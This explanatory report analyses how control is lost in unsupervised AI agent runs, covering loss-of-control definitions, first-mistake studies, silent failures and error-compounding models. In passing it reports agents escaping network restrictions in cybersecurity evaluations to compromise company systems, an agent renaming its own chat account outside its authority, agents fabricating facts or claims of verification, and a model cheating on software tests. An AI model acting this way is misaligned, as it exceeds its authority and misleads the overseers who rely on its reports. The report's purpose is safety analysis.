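# Control failures in unsupervised sequences of AI decisions: how they happen and how to anticipate them

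## What it means to lose control of a run of AI decisions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies let agents edit code, administer servers and manage data on live systems, often with nobody checking each action before it takes effect. A control failure occurs when a chain of these actions changes something and the people responsible can no longer limit, trace, undo or stop the change before it does serious harm. "Control" here has its engineering meaning of keeping a process within safe limits by acting on it and watching the result, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Losing control in this sense includes both an agent breaking out of a test environment and a clean-up job deleting the wrong disks.

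### Agents, harnesses, steps and runs

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model its context (the text it works from), carries out the actions the model specifies, returns the results and determines when to stop. A step is one cycle of reasoning, action and observed result. A run, often called a trajectory in research papers, is the whole sequence of steps from the start of a task to its end.

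*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026), a study of failures in long agent tasks, counts the harness as part of the agent. It is useful to distinguish the two because the harness can fail on its own. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written.

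In an invented example, a company rents disk space from a cloud provider in units called volumes and pays for each one even if nobody uses it. At 2 a.m. every night, a scheduler starts a storage agent and instructs it to find unused volumes and delete them. The agent first fetches a list of all volumes and the date each last had a machine attached. It then looks up labels and owners, decides which volumes to delete, and deletes them with one command per volume. Finally, it posts a summary to a chat channel, where an engineer may read it in the morning. The agent has permission to read everything in the storage account and to delete any volume in it. One of those volumes holds the finance team's closing records, which a machine reads four times a year.

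### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems distinguish three things that people usually call mistakes. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the system visibly not doing what it should. Suppose the storage agent treats any volume that has had no machine attached for 60 days as unused. That rule is the fault. The error is that the finance volume is wrongly listed for deletion. The failure is the loss of records the company needs, which may go unnoticed until the end of the quarter, when the finance team's machine starts up and its disk is missing. An engineer who took the volume off the list at five past two would have corrected the error and prevented the failure, but the fault would still be there the next night.

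"What the system should do" needs pinning down, and Wang and colleagues do so formally. They write a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is a test of whether the outcome is the desired one, *I* a set of conditions that must hold (the invariants), *A* the set of actions the agent has authority to take, and *B* the budget. A run is an alternating sequence of states *x*, actions *a* and observations *o*:

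*x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ

The agent completes the task if *G* holds in the last state. The completion is policy-compliant if every action is also in *A* and every invariant holds wherever it applies. If the specification permits, an agent can also end a run safely without completing the task, by declining it or passing it to a person.

Under these definitions, a run can succeed and fail at once. If *G* is "no unused volumes remain", the storage agent can satisfy *G* while deleting the finance records. The run then fails on *I*, but only if someone included those records in *I* beforehand. Similarly, an unauthorised disclosure of data is a safety failure no matter how good the final answer is. A malformed command that the agent notices and corrects is an error but not a failure.

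### The control loop

Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a matter of control in their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that finds hazards by examining control actions and feedback. A controller, which can be a person or a program, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback it can use to determine their effects. Its job is to enforce constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a safe limit on the pressure in a deep-water well.

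To choose an action, a controller also needs some picture of the process's current state, which engineers call the process model. In a simple thermostat, this is one number, the latest temperature reading. An agent's process model is harder to identify because it consists of whatever the context holds at that moment, such as a list the agent fetched, notes it wrote, or a conclusion from ten steps earlier.

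For the storage agent, the process is the company's storage, the control action is the delete command, and the constraint is that no volume with data anybody needs may be deleted. The agent gets little feedback, because the provider's reply confirms that the deletion went through but not whether anybody needed the data.

Control is lost when the control actions no longer keep the process within its limits, even if the controller is still issuing commands and every command takes effect. Leveson and Thomas describe how this happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which the software registered as a landing, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The command would have been right after touchdown, but the software's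 process model wrongly showed the spacecraft as already on the ground.

Missing feedback can cause similar damage on a smaller scale. The rudder pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Giving the pilots the missing cue was a better remedy than strengthening the pedals, because it addressed the cause of the excessive braking.

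An agent's run usually involves more than one control loop. The storage agent controls the storage, and the harness controls the agent by limiting its permissions or its number of steps. The engineer controls both the agent and the harness, using the morning summary as feedback. The innermost loop repeats every few seconds and the outermost once a day, so the agent can finish a whole night's deletions before the engineer receives any feedback.

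Control can be lost without an attacker and without any component failing. Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the results. As Leveson and Thomas point out, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. They give the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device worked as designed and disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

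Leveson and Thomas would agree that somebody made a mistake in these cases, since they trace such accidents to flaws in the engineering process. The Lander's software requirements, for example, left out the false signals from the legs. But each part can still satisfy its own requirements, they argue, so a search for a broken part finds nothing. That search is hard even to set up for an agent, because nobody has written requirements for each decision a language model might make.

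Wang and colleagues describe a run of this kind. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Renaming the account was odd and outside the task's authority, but the chat software accepted it as a valid command from an administrator. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the way the steps connected and the lack of any pause for checking.

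### Definitions of a control failure

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines AI developers that use coding agents in their own research. By its definition, a developer loses control when it no longer has the "reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" AI agents' changes to its code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious loss to the organisation or society.

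The other definition comes from the first thematic brief of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. By this definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The panel announced the brief in September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*.

The two definitions overlap a good deal, but they differ on the storage agent. Any engineer could stop that agent by switching off the scheduler, and the agent would do nothing to prevent it, so one would hesitate to say that anybody had lost control of it under the UN definition. The workshop paper's definition concerns the changes rather than the system, and it includes a time limit. Control has failed under this definition once the finance volume is deleted without a copy, because nobody can reverse the deletion and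 nobody was in a position to halt it in time. This fits a run of decisions better, so a control failure here means the loss of the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes a run makes, in time to prevent serious loss.

In that definition, "reliable" rules out luck. A company that recovers its finance records because an accountant happened to copy them the week before did not have control of the deletion. "In time" matters because a safeguard that works can still be worthless if it acts late, and the workshop paper found that delays in monitoring and intervention can have this effect. It also found that routine variation in daily work can gradually weaken the calibration and independence of safeguards, so control may fade without any single event to mark its end. Its analysis rests on a generic scenario pieced together from public documents, so it supports the claim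 that control can lapse in these ways but doesn't show how often it does.

The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines a more dramatic case. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the case combined three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel presents this as one possible route to losing control. The storage agent shows another, because it pursues the goal the company gave it and needs no capability beyond a delete command.

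### Unsupervised runs and how long they last

A run is unsupervised when no person reviews a step before it takes effect. This is true even if people wrote the task, watch a dashboard, or read the logs the next day. It is also true if other software, such as a second AI model, checks every command, because a deletion still goes through before any person can object. Approving the plan at the outset doesn't make the run supervised either, since an engineer who agrees to "delete unused volumes" has not seen which volumes the agent will delete. In many runs, the agent asks permission for some commands and not for others, and the stretches between approvals are unsupervised. Whether a run is supervised does not determine how safe it is. A reviewer can approve a bad command without reading it, and an unsupervised run may be harmless if someone can undo everything it did.

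How much AI agents can do alone is usually expressed as a time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. It estimated that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. On 20 November METR published an update that adds much longer tasks,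 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

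The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act on its own. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks in METR's original suite are also self-contained and can be scored by a program, unlike most real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, far short of a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do on real research. The two sets of tasks differ, so both results can be right. The shorter horizon implied by OpenAI's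 figures looks like the better guide for deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight with the company's own systems.

A run's length is a poor guide to its danger. Wang and colleagues note that the agent in the simulated company took 98 actions but changed only two things outside itself, an account name and a colleague's inbox. The storage agent's nightly run would hardly count as long by METR's measure, since a person could do the same work in an afternoon. Most of its steps only read data, and the deletions are a few commands near the end.

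## How the first error enters a run and why the agent misses it

The storage agent's harmful commands come near the end of its run, but the error behind them is already present when it writes its list of unused volumes. To find out how common this pattern is, researchers read runs step by step and look for the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. If the cloud provider's records wrongly show a volume as empty and the agent deletes it, the data is lost, but the agent has made no mistake by this definition.

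### How people and AI judges marked the mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a test of success. The agent had to resolve a real issue in a software repository in 565 runs, complete a task in a Linux terminal in 1,851, and analyse biological data in 102. The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", although the agents typed commands rather than clicking through applications. Runs averaged 28 steps in software engineering, 33 in the terminal and 10 in science, and the longest had 200.

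Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, if they found one, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led the task away from a solution. Reading a file never counted, because it didn't commit the agent to anything. A later step could make up for a mistake, so a run could contain one and still succeed.

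Rahman and colleagues measured agreement between the two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained it. These are good values for such a task, but the annotators may not have been fully independent. In the science runs, at least, their screen also showed suggestions from an AI judge, which they were told to verify.

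People labeled where the mistakes occurred, and AI judges then classified them. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the coding and terminal runs with these labels and assigned each of 6,967 mistakes to one of 88 types in 10 families, such as planning, reasoning and action. It also judged whether each mistake was new or resulted from an earlier one. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeated the classification. The two agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) and on whether a mistake was new (0.64), but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only at the coarser levels. Both judges are Gemini models, though, so comparing their answers would not reveal errors they share.

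About 1,120 runs contained a first mistake. The agents still solved the task in 343 of these and failed in the other 780 or so. In another 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, the annotators found no single step to blame. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as a gradual build-up of weak decisions. Their findings about what happens after a first mistake therefore leave out a large share of agent failures.

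### What starts a failing run

Faulty actions are the most common kind of mistake, but they often have an earlier cause. They include commands that the system rejects, edits to the wrong file and repeated attempts at something that has already failed. Rahman and colleagues found that they make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while errors of reasoning and planning make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. The judges classed about a third of the action mistakes as fresh, meaning that they did not follow from something earlier, such as a false assumption about which tools were on the machine. Among reasoning mistakes 69% were fresh, and among planning mistakes 46%.

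An engineer who searches a log for error messages will therefore find mostly consequences of the first mistake. In nearly a quarter of the runs that contained a mistake, however, the first one was a bad action.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with different material. They traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models with separate roles work on one task. In one system, a coordinating agent directs a web surfer, a file reader and a programmer. Most of the tasks were questions that take some research. Claude, an AI model, read the full log of each run and filled in a 38-field form on where the fault entered, what it corrupted, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and how anyone responded. The researchers defined the origin of a failure as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run.

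In 40 of the 95 runs, the origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent fabricated a fact, a search result or a claim to have checked something. Some of these agents gave a tool a placeholder, such as dummy text where the key for a map service belonged, and the tool reported success. In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped something in its input. The other 20 origins were garbled handoffs between agents, faulty interfaces, defective instructions and one problem in the environment. In 71 runs, the first error was in a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a page showed, so what engineers call the process model was wrong before any command was.

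In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure when these faults began, the median starting point was 18% of the way through the run, or about step 9 of 50. The failure surfaced a median of 67% of the run's length later.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same order of events in 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided the failure. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. An AI model drafted the labels for these events too, but two people reviewed every failed run and set the final labels, so they are more reliable than those of Wang and colleagues. "Past recovery" is a judgment made in hindsight, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It means that the agent never recovered after that step, though it might have been able to.

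In the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues released, the median first mistake also came at step 7. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams used the same benchmark and mostly the same models from 2025. In the coding runs, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median failed run had 23 steps, so the first mistake typically came after the midpoint. The definition of a mistake may explain part of the delay, since a coding agent that starts by reading the repository can't make one until it commits to something. There is good evidence that the first mistake comes early in terminal tasks and research questions, but this doesn't hold for all agent tasks.

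Which step counts as the first error also depends on what the annotator is looking for. Human annotators had already marked the "decisive" step in each of the 88 runs, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Without using these labels, Claude placed the origin of the failure at the same step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. Where it chose an earlier step, the plan or fact sheet usually already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

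### The agent that renamed its own account

The two readings can differ, as they do for the agent that had to ask Alex Turner for a repository's location and named its own chat account "Alex Turner". Wang and colleagues use this run to demonstrate their method, but it is not one of the 95.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the step where the agent renamed an account instead of searching the company directory for Alex. The rename put a false entry into a shared system. After the agent sent its question to the wrong colleague, its context also contained the false belief that it had asked Alex, and this was the error that persisted. The agent then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer, each of which would have been sensible if the belief had been true.

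Two of the results returned to the agent showed evidence against the belief. Wang and colleagues left the "detection" and "response" fields blank in their form for this run.

Someone looking for the decisive step might choose the message instead of the rename, because the real Alex, if asked, could have given the repository's location whatever the agent's account was called. Correcting the message would have saved the task, but only preventing the rename would have kept the user records intact. An engineer who has to prevent both kinds of damage needs to find both steps, and both are outside the 81 turns that fill most of the log.

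### Faults in the software around the model

Some errors enter a run without any bad decision by the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. It analyses a sample of 385 by hand and sorts the faults into 34 types in four groups.

| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
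|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Defective stopping logic in the AutoGen framework let an agent run on |
| Context and memory | 67 | The CAMEL framework mishandled timestamps when it saved an agent's history |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | SWE-agent passed a tool arguments in the wrong structure |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | MindsDB, a data platform, failed to report errors from a deletion |

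The counts add up to 370 rather than 385, and the symptom and cause counts also fall short of the full sample, so the proportions are approximate.

The most common cause, with 101 cases, was a mismatch between data formats. A language model or a tool produces loosely structured output, and the next program accepts only a strict form. The second most common cause, with 79 cases, was changes in outside software libraries that the agent's code relied on. Both problems are familiar from any software project, but in an agent the model can mistake the resulting errors for facts about the world.

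Many of these faults are harmless because they prevent the unsupervised run from starting. An incompatible library, for example, makes the installation fail. The dangerous faults let the run continue on wrong information. If the harness saved the wrong date for each volume's last use, the storage agent could apply a sensible rule and still delete the finance records. Shah and colleagues also assign 47 faults to a category in which the software suppresses, loses or mishandles errors, and the MindsDB case belongs there. An agent that receives no report of a failed deletion will plan its next step as though the deletion had worked.

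An agent that acts reasonably on a false result has not made a first mistake under the definition. Some of the 588 failures for which no annotator could find a first mistake may have started with a false result.

The catalogue probably undercounts such cases, because people can only report faults they notice, and faults that crash something are easier to notice. Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to rate how relevant the 34 types were to their work, and the average rating was 3.97 out of 5. Most respondents said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. But one developer objected that many failures are outputs that look correct and are logically wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that their categories may need a clearer place for these.

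### Why the agent does not notice

Researchers infer from an agent's text whether it noticed a mistake. Rahman and colleagues had their AI judges read the agent's reasoning after the first mistake in each run and record whether it ever acknowledged the mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, it never did. Agents that did acknowledge the mistake usually did so after the environment printed an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they acknowledged it in only about one run in seven.

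This suggests that agents react to error messages more than to errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by deliberately breaking tools. Six language models worked through 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In most trials, software between the agent and its tools introduced a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter). The fourth returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. An AI judge, which was not told where the faults were, decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge agreed with a human reader on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

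Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Both figures overstate how often the agents noticed the introduced fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had introduced none. Some of those reports concerned genuine errors in the simulated systems, such as a failed login. Compared with that baseline, explicit errors raised the rate by about 65 percentage points and wrong values by only 32.

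Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their plans more often but recovered at about the same rate. Kraishan also told two of the models to check every tool result, which did not change how often they detected faults. Stronger models than these six were in use by the time the paper appeared, so the percentages may already be out of date. The gap in detection between explicit errors and wrong values is more likely to hold, because it agrees with what Rahman and colleagues saw in runs with no artificial faults.

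An "access denied" reply would be an explicit error for the storage agent, but a volume list with one owner's label missing would look just like a correct list.

A plausible wrong value is hard for an agent or a person to notice when there is nothing to compare it to. But agents also miss errors when there is something to compare. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced (72%), the log contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure surfaced. In 32 of those runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the error entered.

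Agents acted on the contrary evidence in 7 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued unchanged. These two groups total 60 runs, or 88% of those with contrary evidence. In one of the 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These percentages are rough. An annotator who knows that a run failed will find the contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of it. The annotator here was an AI model, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often a person would agree with it, although every entry points to a line of the log that others can check. They processed the logs in batches and completed 96 of 203 before their budget ran out, so the completed logs are not a random sample. They set one aside because its final answer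 turned out to be correct. The logs come from public collections from 2025. The rate also varied by system. Contrary evidence appeared in 90% of the long runs of one system and 64% of the short runs of another, and a longer log has more room for a contradiction to turn up.

In most of these runs, the agent had already received the relevant information, but it had no effect on the next step. Even with a wide margin of error, this result suggests that giving an agent more information would help less than it would if the evidence were usually missing.

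### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

In 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent never recovered. Recovery here means that the agent went on to solve the task, which is a lenient test because agents did damage in some of the solved runs. In 72.6% of runs, the agent carried on without correcting the mistake, either by issuing further actions or by declaring the task done. The agent failed to notice the mistake, carried on and never recovered in only 13.7% of runs. By subtraction, the agent must have acknowledged a mistake and still failed in at least 31% of the runs with a first mistake.

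Coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of runs but usually solved the task, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs but seldom solved the task.

| | Software engineering | Computer use (terminal) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved it when the agent noticed the mistake | 76% | 18% |
| Solved it when the agent did not notice | 76% | 16% |

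The two lower rows come from a separate comparison, and for software engineering they don't quite fit the overall figure of 72%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each environment gives. A software repository often comes with tests. A failing test exposes the error even if the agent never suspected one, and a passing test confirms the repair. The terminal tasks offered less feedback, so an agent that knew something was wrong often could not check whether its repair had worked. The science agents both missed their mistakes and failed to fix them, but they account for only 102 runs.

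The explanation is plausible and fits the results of Kraishan's experiment. It remains an interpretation, because Rahman and colleagues compared existing runs and did not add or remove tests to see what changed. Coding and terminal tasks may also differ in difficulty, or in how much damage a single wrong step can do. The comparison of whether agents noticed their errors is weaker still, because the judges did not have the same material to read in both groups. Some coding runs used OpenHands, a harness that does not expose the model's reasoning, but none of the terminal runs used it.

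Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake did little or no better than agents that did not (the two lower rows of the table). This is the study's most surprising result. When all runs are pooled, the agents that noticed even appear to do worse, because agents notice most often in the terminal tasks, where few recover whether or not they notice.

The failed runs in the multi-agent study suggest that noticing a problem helps so little because the response doesn't remove the underlying error. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Wang and colleagues report that no response removed the error and that four removed part of it. In the typical case, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent soon returned to a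 slightly different form of the same loop. The storage agent would do something similar if, after a failed deletion, it tried another command on the same volume and left that volume on the list.

Agents do sometimes repair their errors. Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs and, in each one, followed a fault whose consequences reached the end, so an error that an agent had fully repaired was unlikely to appear in their data. Even so, in most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human labels did, the agents had corrected the labelled error and then failed because of a different one. Rahman and colleagues included solved runs in their sample, so their recovery rate of about 30% is the better estimate.

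That estimate is provisional too. Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery, noticing and the contrast between domains "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. Their manuscript also still has placeholders for some of the supporting analyses. Most of the runs come from models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models solve more of these tasks, but the results for reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment are a reason not to assume that they also catch more of their own mistakes.

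### Runs that end without a sign of failure

A silent failure is a failed run whose last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues put the share of silent failures in coding and terminal runs at 84.1% in their text and 83.5% in a chart. The share was 70.7% in software engineering runs and 87.6% in terminal runs. These figures come directly from the step labels, so they don't depend on an AI judge's reading of what the agent noticed.

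The definition is narrow, however, because it considers only the last step. Someone who read the whole log of a silent failure might see the problem at once. Any of the 588 failures without a marked mistake would also count as silent automatically, since every step in them is labeled "correct". The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a careful reader of the log would miss such failures. It is more useful for estimating how often someone who sees only the end of a run would miss them. Engineers who read a summary in the morning are usually in that position.

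The run with the renamed account ended on such a step, with the agent reporting that no reply had come yet. The storage agent would likewise end its run by posting an accurate list of the volumes it deleted, with the finance volume as one name among many.

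## How one error spreads over many steps

One wrong entry on the storage agent's list is enough to destroy the finance records. The chance of such an entry somewhere in a run depends on the run's length as well as on the agent's skill. The simplest way to calculate it is to treat every step as a separate gamble. Each step goes wrong with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and a single wrong step spoils the run. A run of *n* steps then stays clean with probability

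(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. For a 99% chance, its error rate per step has to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps instead. The chance of an error-free run falls to *s* after *n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *p*) steps, or roughly 0.69/*p* when *s* is 50%.

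| Error rate per step | Chance of a clean 100-step run | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.01% | about 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take about ten times as many steps before it is likely to have made an error.

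### A half-life for agents

Different agents divide the same task into different numbers of steps, so step counts are awkward for comparing them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In his model, an agent runs a constant risk of failing (a constant hazard rate) for every minute a human expert would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

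*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is METR's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. An agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon a seventh, and its 99% horizon one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

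Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his curve implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had estimated 15. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

He changed his mind about the constant risk in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

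*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

Here *λ* sets the time scale. The risk per minute is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. At 0.6, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which matters because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

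### When one wrong step follows another

Errors in real runs are correlated. The storage agent's 60-day rule will make it misjudge every volume that people use once a quarter, rather than a random one in a hundred.

Rahman and colleagues measured this dependence from the step labels in their software engineering and terminal runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in the software engineering runs and 5.3% in the terminal runs. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, or 11 to 14 times as high.

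The simplest model with such a dependence is a Markov chain with two states, "correct" and "wrong", in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, *b* the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and *w* the long-run share of wrong steps. Wrong steps follow either correct steps or other wrong steps, so the share must satisfy

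*w* = *a*(1 − *w*) + *bw*, which gives *w* = *a* / (1 + *a* − *b*)

| | Software engineering | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps (*w*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average length of a streak of wrong steps, 1/(1 − *b*) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

Clustering puts the same number of wrong steps into fewer runs. If 4.8% of steps were wrong independently of one another, about 25% of coding runs of average length (28 steps) would have no errors. In the chain, 43% have none. A first error is less likely than the overall error rate suggests, but more errors usually follow it.

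The share of mistakes that the AI judges classed as fresh also fell, from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. By the judges' classification, most mistakes in the last third resulted from earlier ones.

### Damage that outlasts the wrong step

In the chain, an agent returns to correct steps after about two wrong ones, but the damage from a wrong decision remains until something repairs it. The chain counts only the wrong decisions, so it leaves out this lasting damage. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database work. An agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to filter out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the results are too high, even though each later query may be sensible.

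The same algebra describes the damage if the two states are "intact" and "damaged". Suppose a step damages an intact state with probability *p* and repairs a damaged one with probability *r*. In the long run, the state is damaged *p*/(*p* + *r*) of the time. With *p* at 3% and *r* at 60%, that is 4.8% of the time, as in the coding runs. If repair is as rare as damage, the state is damaged 50% of the time. If nothing repairs the state, the formula for independent errors applies again, and with *p* still at 3%, 57% of runs are damaged after 28 steps and 95% after 100.

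The step labels are not enough to determine *r*, because they mark wrong decisions but not repairs. The agent that renamed its own account made its decisive errors in a couple of steps, but the resulting false belief lasted for the rest of the run.

### Why losses can grow with the square of the run

Researchers met this problem before language models existed, in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A program trained on recordings of a good driver has examples only from the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the verge, it faces a situation missing from its training and is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound because the program's own actions determine which situations it faces next. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

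The reason for the square is simple. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step as long as it is in familiar territory, and that after its first mistake it may get every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step *t* of a *T*-step task then costs up to *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding this up over all possible starting points gives an expected loss of at most

*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

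With *ε* at 0.1%, this is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 20 in a task of 200. The longer task has twice as many steps where an error can occur, and each error has, on average, twice as many later steps it can affect.

If the program can always recover within *k* steps, it loses at most *k* steps to a mistake, wherever the mistake occurs. The expected loss is then at most *εTk*, which grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the same program could recover within five steps, it would lose on average at most half a step in the 100-step task and one step in the 200-step task. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the program over several episodes of interaction.

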